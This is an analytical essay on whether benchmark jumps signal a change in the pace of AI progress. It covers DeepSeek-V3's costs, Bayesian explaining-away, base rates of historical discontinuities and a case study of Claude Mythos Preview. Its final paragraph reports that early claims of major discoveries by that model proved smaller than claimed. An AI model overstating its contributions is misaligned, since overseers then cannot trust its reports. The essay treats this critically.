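DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported a training cost of about $6 million. The model scored 133.1 on the ECI, about a point below the trend for non-reasoning models for its release date, so there was no capability jump to explain. But the low cost made many people think DeepSeek had made a breakthrough.

Amodei disagreed. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three or four times less. He judged V3 about a factor of two worse in compute terms, so even an eightfold saving would have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was on trend at best, "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He did credit DeepSeek with real engineering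 innovations, including a more extreme use of mixture of experts.

Amodei had an interest in this conclusion. He runs a competitor, and he wrote the essay to defend American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Those restrictions would look less useful if a Chinese company had found a way to use far fewer chips. He was also the source for Sonnet's cost and gave only a rough figure.

Amodei's arithmetic holds up if his judgement of V3's quality is right. If Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 was five times cheaper. Amodei considered V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall 2.2- to 3.2-fold in that time. Doubling that to account for V3's lower quality gives an expected saving of 4.5- to 6.3-fold, and the fivefold saving is within that range.

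The quality judgement is harder to defend. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, objects that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was a newer version, from October 2024. On the ECI, the original Sonnet scored 130.0 and the October version 134.3. V3 was three points ahead of the original, equivalent to almost twice the compute, whereas Amodei's calculation put it behind by a factor of two. Correcting for this reduces the expected saving to between 1.2- and 1.7-fold, and V3 looks three or four times as efficient as the trend predicts. If the October version is the right comparison, V3 was only slightly behind, and its advantage over the trend shrinks to less than twofold. Epoch AI's 90% interval for V3's score is seven points wide, so the index can't show which Sonnet V3 was closer to.

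Even the largest of these figures equals only about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress. The savings also came mostly from engineering that a developer can adopt only once. Another company using the same methods would get a better model from the same compute, but repeating the gain would take a different invention. V3 was somewhere between an ordinary step and a modest one-off gain.

In January 2025, DeepSeek added reinforcement learning to V3 and released the result as R1. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in reaction. Amodei wrote in an essay that R1 was much less interesting than V3 as engineering, since it essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1. But R1 used the method that was changing how quickly frontier models improved. Amodei added that every company still spent little on this stage of training, that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains,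 and that developers were working to raise it to hundreds of millions.

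## Update the probability of a regime change

Evidence of a large training run usually makes a regime change less likely, but doesn't rule it out. The run accounts for a lead that would otherwise need another cause. Finding one cause of an effect makes another less probable, a pattern called explaining away.

In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. If nobody has looked at the lawn, learning that the sprinkler was on doesn't change the probability of rain. Once somebody has seen that the grass is wet, the same news makes rain less likely. Pearl (1987) says that two causes of a common consequence compete only after someone has confirmed the consequence. Similarly, knowing that a company is training a huge AI model may lead people to expect a high score, but that expectation is not evidence for or against a regime change. Once the model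 gets a high score, knowing its size makes a regime change less likely than the score alone would suggest.

### An example with three yes-or-no facts

Let R mean that a regime change has happened, X that the developer trained the model with an unusually large amount of compute, and J that the model jumped well above the calendar trend. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Before the score is known, R has a 10% probability and X has a 20% probability, and the two are independent. The probability of J depends on both.

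| | Large run | Ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Regime change | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| No regime change | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A regime change on its own produces a jump only 60% of the time, since it may be too recent or too gradual to show in one model. The 5% covers lucky scores and faults in the index.

Suppose the model jumps. If there was a regime change, the chance of that was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.66. If there wasn't, it was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.16. By Bayes' rule,

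$$P(R\mid J)=\frac{0.1\times0.66}{0.1\times0.66+0.9\times0.16}=0.31$$

The jump has roughly tripled the probability of a regime change, from 10% to 31%. Now suppose the developer reveals that the run was unusually large. Only the left-hand column of the table still matters, and

$$P(R\mid J,X)=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.6}=0.14$$

If the developer reveals instead that the run was ordinary, the right-hand column gives 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%.

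Learning about the large run doesn't quite bring the probability of a regime change back to 10%, because a jump is more likely with both causes (0.9) than with the run alone (0.6). If the run alone also had a 0.9 chance of producing a jump, the probability of a regime change would return to exactly 10%.

Outsiders rarely know the size of a run for certain. Suppose a leaked chip order makes it 90% likely that the run was large. The probability of a regime change is then a weighted average of the two cases, 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 57%, or about 19%. The jump has already raised the probability of a large run from 20% to 60%, so the leak must be six times as likely after a large run as after an ordinary one to raise it to 90%. The averaging assumes that the leak is evidence about the regime change only through the size of the run. A leaked memo that mentioned both the chips and a research breakthrough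 would need separate treatment.

Evidence about the run can itself be explained away. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) describes a man who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold or be allergic to a cat. Small paw prints on the furniture suggest a cat and make a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog barking in the next room. The dog could have left the prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again. Like the paw prints, a high price for a new model is indirect evidence. It suggests a large model and a large run, which lowers the probability of a regime change. If it turns out that the developer raised its prices because it was short of chips, the forecaster should undo much of that reduction.

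### Looking up the inputs can move the probability either way

In the example, someone who has seen the jump but not the inputs gives a large run a probability of 60%. Checking the inputs will then lower the probability of a regime change to 14% with a chance of 60%, or raise it to 57% with a chance of 40%. The average is

$$0.6\times 0.143+0.4\times 0.571=0.314$$

which is the 31% from before the check. This is true of any evidence. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the rule that the expected probability after seeing the evidence must equal the probability before it:

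$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \lnot E)\,P(\lnot E)$$

Here H is any hypothesis and E any piece of evidence. Statisticians know the rule as the law of total expectation.

Arguments about jumps often break this rule. Some people see a high score, feel fairly sure that a big training run explains it, and still quote the probability of a regime change they would hold if they had no idea about the inputs. If they expect the check to lower their probability on average, they should lower it now. The opposite mistake is to assume that the check can't raise the probability. Anyone who would become less worried on learning of a large run has to become more worried on learning that the run was ordinary. The rise is larger here, 26 percentage points against a fall of 17, because an ordinary run is the less likely result.

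### When a large run makes a regime change more likely

Explaining away isn't a law of probability, and sometimes finding one cause makes the other more likely. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified what decides between the two, a property of the causes' interaction that they call product synergy. For two causes that are independent beforehand, Henrion and Druzdzel give the exact condition. In the notation used here, finding X lowers the probability of R if

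$$P(J\mid R,X)\;P(J\mid \lnot R,\lnot X)\;<\;P(J\mid R,\lnot X)\;P(J\mid \lnot R,X)$$

In the table, the left side is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, and the right side is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so the condition holds. It holds whenever each cause can produce the effect by itself and neither interferes with the other.

But finding one cause can make another more likely when the two work mainly in combination. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, smoke may come from a fire, which needs both flammable material and an ignition source. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should think an ignition source more likely than before. A similar case in AI is a new training method that works well only in very large runs. Suppose a jump has a 90% chance if the developer has such a method and uses it in a large run, a 10% chance with only the method or only a large run, and a 5% chance with neither.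 With the same starting probabilities as before, seeing the jump raises the probability that the developer has the method to 33%, and learning that the run was large raises it to 50%.

An unobserved cause can also make finding one cause raise the probability of another. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, constructed a case with three possible causes. When the third is known to be present or absent, finding the first makes the second less likely. But if the third is unknown and has a 50% chance, the effect occurs with probability 0.99 when the first two causes are both present, 0.5 when only one is, and 0.3 when neither is. Since 0.99 × 0.3 is more than 0.5 × 0.5, finding the first cause now makes the second more likely. Roughly, the first cause makes the hidden one less likely, which leaves more for the second to explain. Heavy tuning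 for a benchmark could be a hidden cause of this kind. Causes that work separately, like rain and sprinklers, don't have this problem.

The most important exception for AI arises when R and X are not independent. Suppose regime changes tend to lead to large runs, so that the probability of a large run is 90% after a regime change and still 20% otherwise. The jump then raises the probability of a regime change to 38%. Learning that the run was large raises it further to 43%, while learning that the run was ordinary lowers it to 14%.

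We can also update on the large run first and the jump second. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The large run multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability to 33%. Given the large run, the jump multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability to 43%. The run explains the jump, so the jump adds little evidence of a regime change, but the run itself is still evidence of one.

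The table shows how strong the link must be by varying only the chance of a large run after a regime change.

| Chance of a large run after a regime change | Regime change, given the jump | Then told the run was large | Then told it was ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 8% | 60% |
| 20% (no link) | 31% | 14% | 57% |
| 67% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 90% | 38% | 43% | 14% |

At 67%, the size of the run makes no difference. In the top row, regime changes make large runs less common, so finding a large run lowers the probability of a regime change below the original 10%.

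Both kinds of link are realistic. The top row fits a developer that finds a much more efficient method and so doesn't need a big run, as OpenAI arguably did with GPT-5. In the other direction, a developer that sees steep gains in small experiments has a good reason to spend more on a large run. Researchers whose work AI has sped up also want more compute for experiments.

Revenue is a slower route, in which better models attract customers whose payments fund more chips. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its largest compute commitment so far, which its finance chief said was meant "to keep pace with our unprecedented growth". The company's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) puts the deal at about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, starting in 2027.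 Anthropic (2026) said in announcing a separate agreement with Amazon that growth was straining its infrastructure, and that it expected nearly one gigawatt from that deal by the end of 2026.

These deals show a clear link between revenue and compute, but they don't show that a regime change caused the revenue growth. Revenue can triple because a good product sells well, even while research continues at its old pace. Some of the new chips will also be used only to serve customers, not to train models. And capacity that arrives in 2027 can't have trained a model released in 2026. So the revenue link is probably weak for the first model after a regime change, and treating R and X as independent may be accurate enough. The link could be strong for models released a year or two later, and by then a large training run might no longer be evidence against a regime change.

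### Using the size of the residual

Calling a run just "large" discards most of the information from the earlier calculations, while the residual keeps it. A run twice the usual size and one ten times the usual size both count as X, though they account for very different leads.

Take the model that scored six points above the trend. With twice the usual compute and a return of 6.5 points per e-fold, its residual is 1.5 points. Suppose a regime change would add 4 points on average beyond what the inputs predict, and that the residual has a standard error of 3 points. This is about the size of error found earlier, where the 90% interval was 4.8 points either side. The question is how much more probable a given residual is under a bell curve centred on 4 than under one centred on zero. For a residual *r*, an effect *d* and an error σ, this likelihood ratio is

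$$\text{LR}=\exp\left(\frac{d\,r-d^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

An analyst who ignores the inputs treats all six points as unexplained. The ratio is then exp(16/9), or 5.9, and a starting probability of 10% rises to 40%. If the analyst counts the inputs, *r* is 1.5, the ratio is exp(−2/9), or 0.80, and the probability falls from 10% to 8%.

A result well above the calendar trend can still lower the probability of a regime change. A regime change of this kind was supposed to add four points beyond what the inputs explained, but the model's residual was only one and a half, which is closer to zero than to four. The break-even point is a residual of two, half the expected effect, and any smaller residual lowers the probability. In the first yes-or-no example, the probability couldn't fall below 10%, because a jump was always more likely with a regime change than without one, whatever the size of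 the run.

The result depends heavily on the return to compute and the size of the run. The table uses residuals from the earlier example and the same 10% starting point.

| Compute | Return, points per e-fold | Residual | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a regime change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | any | 6.0 | 5.9 | 40% |
| 2 × usual | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 2 × usual | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 16% |
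| 2 × usual | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 2 × usual | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 4 × usual | 6.5 | −3.0 | 0.11 | 1% |

The 8% figure assumes the highest return in the plausible range. At a central value of about 5, a doubled run brings the probability most of the way back to its starting point. For this model, the probability falls below 10% only if the return is above 5.8.

The 40% is too high even for someone who knows nothing about this particular run, because a sensible analyst would already allow for training runs varying in size. Suppose this variation gives scores a standard deviation of 4 points. Combined with the 3-point error, the total is 5 points, which lowers the likelihood ratio for a six-point lead from 5.9 to 1.9 and the probability from 40% to 17%. Much of the fall from 40% to 8% therefore comes from correcting for the usual variation in run size. Learning this run's actual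 inputs then lowers the probability from 17% to 8%.

The 4-point effect is also an assumption, and it is doubtful for very recent changes. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year only a month before the model came out, the change would have added just 1.2 points by the release. A residual of 1.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for such a change, which is almost no evidence either way. The same residual is moderate evidence against a change that had several months to build up.

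The calculation covers only regime changes that leave a residual. A lasting increase in the growth rate of compute needn't leave one, so a residual of zero isn't evidence against that kind of change. Evidence for or against it has to come from the growth of the inputs.

### Explanations found afterwards

The discussion so far has assumed that a run found to be large really was large. In practice, someone sees a surprising score, looks for an explanation and finds one, such as a new data centre, a high price or a remark by an employee. How much this evidence should change anyone's estimate depends on how often the same search would have turned up such an explanation if the run had been ordinary.

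In the yes-or-no example, suppose a determined search always finds a large-run story when the run was large, and finds one with probability *f* when it wasn't. Finding a story after the jump then changes the 31% as follows.

| Chance of finding a story for an ordinary run (*f*) | Probability of a regime change once someone finds one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 30% |
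| 1 | 31% |

If an input story can be found nine times out of ten even when the regime has changed, finding one lowers the probability of a regime change by only about one percentage point. Failing to find one would raise the probability to 57%, but that happens only 4% of the time. If an input story can be found for any jump, finding one doesn't change the probability.

Yudkowsky's essay has an example of reasoning with *f* equal to 1. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described in 1631 how their accusers argued. They said an evil life proved that a woman was a witch, and that a good life did too, because witches take care to appear virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. Someone following a single trial would hear only one argument from each pair, and it might sound reasonable. Yudkowsky says this is why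 scientists write down their predictions in advance.

Such arguments are easy to make about the inputs to AI models. In the table of residuals, different choices of compute and return, all defensible, moved the probability of a regime change from 40% down to 1% for the same score. Even careful people run this risk. Brundage's adjustment for AlphaGo's hardware and staff was reasonable, but he made it after the result was public.

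The remedy is to settle the inputs and the formula before the score arrives. Before a model's release, an analyst can write down the estimated training compute with its range, the return to compute, the trend line and version of the index, and the number of points that a regime change should add. Once the score is out, the analyst enters it into the formula and reports the result, whatever it is. Evidence about compute often appears only after release, but the analyst can still decide beforehand which sources to trust if they disagree and how to turn the evidence into an estimate, for example by counting chips and assuming a stated utilisation.

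Once a score is out, the analyst can still take two weaker precautions. One is to have a colleague who hasn't seen the score estimate the inputs. The other is to run the same search on models that landed on the trend and whose training compute is now known. If the search finds an "unusually large run" for half of those models, then *f* is about 0.5, and the explanation should get the modest weight in the middle of the table.

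### Where the starting probability comes from

All these results depend on the initial 10%. The history of other technologies might suggest a better number. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for sudden leaps in technological progress. It measures each leap, or discontinuity, by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a technology was at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and is now at 800. It has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

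AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, in which at least a century of progress came at once and the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust ones. Nuclear weapons, the best-known of the ten, brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in energy released per weight of explosive. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities.

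These rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, partly by asking people for suggestions, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The size of a leap also depends on the curve drawn through the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a curve that was already accelerating towards infinity. The record includes two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more.

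None of the jumps now in dispute would appear in such a record either. The ECI's trend line rises 14 points a year, so a model would have to score 140 points above it to be ten years early. The base rate of century-long jumps is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a six-point jump. Because it is a base rate for jumps, it also can't be used as the starting probability of a regime change.

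What AI Impacts found about growth rates is more useful. In several trends, progress continued at a very different pace after the break.

| Trend | Turning point | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Warmest superconductor | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
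| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

The size of the jump was a poor guide to the size of the change in pace. The superconductor was 140 years ahead of trend and the Fairey Delta 2 only 19. Land speed records had no discontinuity of ten years or more when measured against a single straight line through all of them, yet their pace rose about ninetyfold. By contrast, the *Great Eastern* was a huge leap in ship size, but about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

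About 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The investigators made this count quickly and thought it needed checking. It shows that changes of pace usually came with jumps, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps came with changes of pace. Twenty trends had a discontinuity of ten years or more, so the two coincided at least once in 70% of them. But those trends had 88 discontinuities in total, and the count shows only that at least 14 of these, or 16%, came with a change of pace. The 31% from the first example lies between these figures, though the range is too wide for this to be much of a test. Some of the overlap may also come from sparse data. When data points are 50 or 100 years apart, as they are for books, a change of pace between two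 of them looks like a jump.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts calls the general base rate of large discontinuities extremely low and finds none of the arguments for treating AI differently convincing, though it considers the question open. It responds to the argument that AI will speed up AI research by noting that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate. It would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth. The review predates today's coding agents, so its judgement on feedback deserves less weight now than its point about base rates.

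The ECI's own history is more relevant but very short. Between February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA models, and September 2026, the frontier's slope clearly changed once. One change in about three and a half years suggests a chance of around 13% in any given six months. A single event can't support a precise rate, and the true figure could easily be 3% or 30%, but 10% seems a reasonable starting point.

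People who start with a different probability of a regime change can still use the same evidence. In the first example, where R and X are independent, the jump multiplies the odds of a regime change by 4.1 if the size of the run is unknown, 1.5 if it was large and 12 if it was ordinary.

| Starting probability | After the jump | Run was large | Run was ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 3% | 20% |
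| 10% | 31% | 14% | 57% |
| 30% | 64% | 39% | 84% |

A sceptic who starts with a 2% probability of a regime change and a believer who starts at 30% will still be far apart after learning that the run was large. But if they accept the same chances of a jump, they should agree on the factor by which this news changes the odds. If they don't, they disagree about how large runs and regime changes affect scores, and they can look for evidence on that.

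## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, but the company published almost nothing about the size of the training run, so outsiders had to judge the jump from one good chart and a few clues.

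### The measurement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the AECI, which puts about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI and ECI scores directly.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic took each of its models at its best setting and dropped any that hadn't beaten all the earlier ones. It fitted one straight line up to a chosen model and another from there on, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three models as the breakpoint, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind those extremes. Growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Claude Opus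 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

A one-off jump would produce the same pattern. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the announcement, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year. If the slope didn't change, a jump of that size would make progress look 3.6 times as fast over the two months since Opus 4.6, but 2.2 times as fast over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5. The high ratio therefore comes largely from the short window.

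The 5.8 points equal about five months of progress at Anthropic's old pace, but the 5.8 figure is uncertain. If the two lines in the April chart met at Opus 4.6, their slopes would imply a lead of nearly nine points. The old line's slope also fell from 15.7 to 13.6 between the two documents. Both fits stop at Opus 4.6, so Anthropic probably changed its data or its index in between.

Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars were wide for Mythos Preview because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. The company considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It also said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

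### What other tests added

METR tested an early version of the model in March. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR published the result on 8 May with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

This result is consistent with either a jump or no jump. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. At METR's estimated pace since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, the best horizon should have reached about 19 hours by 7 April without a jump. But if the true horizon was at the top of the interval, it grew as much in two months as it would have in more than six at that pace.

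Forecasts of the horizon varied even more. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted about 16 hours based on how time horizons related to general capability scores in 14 reasoning models. Todd expected around 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated 87. In *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader used another's coding-benchmark estimates to calculate that the horizon had grown 5.7-fold since Opus 4.6, to nearly 70 hours. The reader who made those estimates had not published them because nobody knew the highest possible score on that benchmark. METR's interval excludes the two longest forecasts, at least for the early version.

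Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published just after this period on 11 June, provides the clearest outside evidence of a jump. On an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, the April version of the model scored about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities than before but had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them.

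The cyber index makes it unlikely that Anthropic's choice of benchmarks created the whole lead. But the index covers only one skill, and a model can be further ahead in one skill than overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also about three months ahead on the index, so part of the advance may not have been specific to Anthropic.

Mythos Preview looked much more ordinary when compared with the whole industry. Todd reports that outside attempts to convert its AECI score to the public scale gave about 161, roughly on the industry's trend, and he had heard that this was probably a little high. The writer Ramez Naam did one of the conversions using a Claude model, and at least one older model's score on his chart didn't match the public figure. A reader also pointed out that the conversions use Anthropic's own data, so they aren't a second measurement. Both results can still be right if Anthropic had been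 behind the industry.

### Clues about the inputs

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview with about 10²⁷ FLOP. He later lowered this to perhaps 5×10²⁶. The lower figure comes from Rainier, an Amazon data centre with about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which could perform about 1.7×10²⁷ eight-bit operations a month at full speed. If Anthropic used a third of it for three months at 30% utilisation, the total is

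$$1.7\times10^{27}\times 3\times\tfrac13\times 0.3\approx 5\times10^{26}$$

A reader of the same essay assumed 300,000 such chips at 40% utilisation and got 1.3×10²⁷, 2.5 times as much. Both calculations start from the computing power Anthropic probably had and assume how much of it went into one model, so neither is evidence that the company did an unusually large training run.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that 10²⁷ is roughly what Epoch AI's trend for the largest training runs predicts, so by that standard extra compute does not explain the jump. But the 5.8-point lead is over Anthropic's own earlier models, and outsiders had no reliable compute figures for those.

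Price is a better basis for comparing Anthropic's own models. Todd says Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* gives the same prices for its successor. However, Anthropic may have charged extra for a model that no competitor could match and few customers could buy. Leaked material also described a new tier of models, called Capybara, that was larger than Opus.

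Greenblatt attributed the advance mainly to a larger or better pretraining run. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, but kept the details secret. These accounts are compatible, since a company with a better training method has reason to use it in a larger run, but we can't tell from them how much of the lead came from compute alone.

### How much compute would explain the lead?

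With a return of *β* points per e-fold, a lead of 5.8 points requires effective compute to exceed Anthropic's usual path by a factor of

$$m=e^{5.8/\beta}$$

*m* is about 2.4 at 6.5 points per e-fold, the high figure from fitting all models together. It is 3.2 at the central value of 5 points, and 4.3 at 4 points. Better algorithms count towards *m* too. A method that made training 1.5 times as efficient as expected would reduce the compute needed at 6.5 points per e-fold to about 1.6 times the usual amount.

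The price suggests that Mythos Preview may be five times as large as Opus 4.6. If it is, and Anthropic trained both on the same amount of text, its pretraining took five times the compute. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, or 1.26-fold in two months. The run would then be about four times as large as two months of normal growth predicts, enough to explain the whole lead at any return above 4.2.

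These returns come from the public ECI. An AECI point may represent a different gain in ability, because the two indices use different benchmarks and Anthropic may have fixed its scale with a different version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Working entirely in AECI points avoids the conversion. The lead equals 0.43 years of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. If compute grew fourfold and efficiency threefold in a normal year, effective compute grew twelvefold, and the run needed 12^0.43, or about 2.9, times the usual effective compute. If efficiency grew sixfold instead, the run needed 3.9 times the usual amount.

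This second calculation still assumes that Anthropic's training runs grew as fast as its spending, and the price argument assumes that Opus 4.6 was a typical run for its date. If Anthropic built Opus 4.6 on an older, smaller base model, a run five times as large might have been only slightly above the company's long-term trend. The calculations show only that an input explanation is plausible.

This settles little, as updating the 10% starting probability of a regime change shows. We again assume that a regime change would add four points beyond what the inputs predict. The error should be larger than before, perhaps five points instead of three, because Anthropic's error bars were wide and its compute history was missing. At a return of 5, a run four times the usual size leaves a residual of −1.1 points and lowers the probability to 6%. The probability stays at 10% if the run was twice the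 usual size and rises to 17% if it was the usual size. As before, these numbers don't cover a lasting increase in how fast training runs grow.

### Did AI assistance cause the bend?

Anthropic's policy covered a narrower possibility, that AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. The system card gives four reasons for rejecting it, the most important of which concerns productivity. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. The company estimated that this gain would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It added that doubling the pace would take productivity gains roughly ten times larger.

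The survey was an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff chose from a fixed set of answers, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have influenced them. The survey asked about core team projects, so it may have missed slower parts of the job, such as planning and coordination. Anthropic didn't expect quick reactions to such a question to be reliable.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt mainly complained that readers couldn't tell what "productivity" meant. On the most straightforward reading, AI helped as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He thought the true figure was closer to 1.55, and said a real fourfold gain would make him expect fully automated AI research much sooner. He wanted Anthropic to publish the question, say how seriously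 it took the answers, and ask staff who had thought carefully about the definitions.

People can easily overestimate such gains when they imagine doing their current work without AI. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes when it would take her a day by hand. If she would otherwise have skipped the chart, AI hasn't saved her a day. Greenblatt thought that asking how many times longer current work would take without AI might give answers between 3 and 20, even when the real productivity gain was about 1.6-fold.

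Commenters on the LessWrong version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* added that speeding up one stage of a project helps only until another stage becomes the bottleneck. Greenblatt agreed but doubted this was the main reason for the gap.

METR (2026) found lower figures in a survey published in May. Respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR also suspected that the highest answers were exaggerated.

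Even a true fourfold gain needn't double overall progress. Greenblatt's calculation assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If researchers work *L* times as fast with the same compute for experiments, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\tfrac23L^{w}+\tfrac13$$

The weight *w* measures how much research depends on labour rather than experiments. His central value is 0.55, but he finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

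| Weight on labour | Overall speed-up if staff work 4× as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 39× |
| 0.30 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.70 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Anthropic said that doubling progress would take ten times the surveyed gain, which fits a weight of about 0.25, slightly below Greenblatt's range. The company didn't publish the weight it used. At Greenblatt's central value, a true fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to its threshold, and at 0.7 it would put the company over. So Anthropic is probably right that progress was below twofold, but mainly because the survey answer was too high. Its claim of a tenfold margin is much less convincing.

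The bend also can't reflect much help from Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic made the model's first version available for wide internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so any AI acceleration in building it must have come largely from older models. Anthropic gave this as another reason why the bend didn't show that the new model had crossed the threshold.

Greenblatt called that argument backward, though he considered this only a minor or moderate problem. If weaker models had already sped up research enough to bend the trend, the stronger one should speed it up even more. His objection seems correct. The timing helps identify which model was responsible, but it can't rule out AI as the cause.

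The timing is more useful when combined with the estimates for those older models. In an earlier survey, 16 Anthropic employees reported an average 2.5-fold gain from Opus 4.6. Greenblatt's formula converts that to an overall speed-up of 1.4, or 1.6 with the highest weight on labour. His own guess for Opus 4.5 was a 1.3-fold gain in labour, which the formula converts to only 1.1. Amodei said in February that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15–20% in total. None of these reaches 1.86, the lowest of Anthropic's slope ratios. AI assistance may have contributed to the jump, but on these estimates it would explain only part of it.

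Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. This is also the hardest evidence to check. Outside reviewers received more detail than the public did, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already noted that the company's February assessment relied substantially on non-public evidence. The interviews covered only gains that Anthropic could identify, and researchers may not notice how many extra experiments routine coding help let them run. If the account is right, it counts against AI speeding up AI research as the explanation. People could still have started a regime change, since human researchers can also discover a method that keeps producing gains as developers scale it up.

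Finally, Anthropic said that when it investigated early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had carefully carried out a human's plan. This is a reason not to take enthusiastic reports at face value. But Anthropic acknowledged that it followed up only on positive claims, so its check could find exaggerated contributions but would miss any that nobody noticed. The check also concerned what the finished model could do for its successors, so it is weak evidence about what caused the bend.

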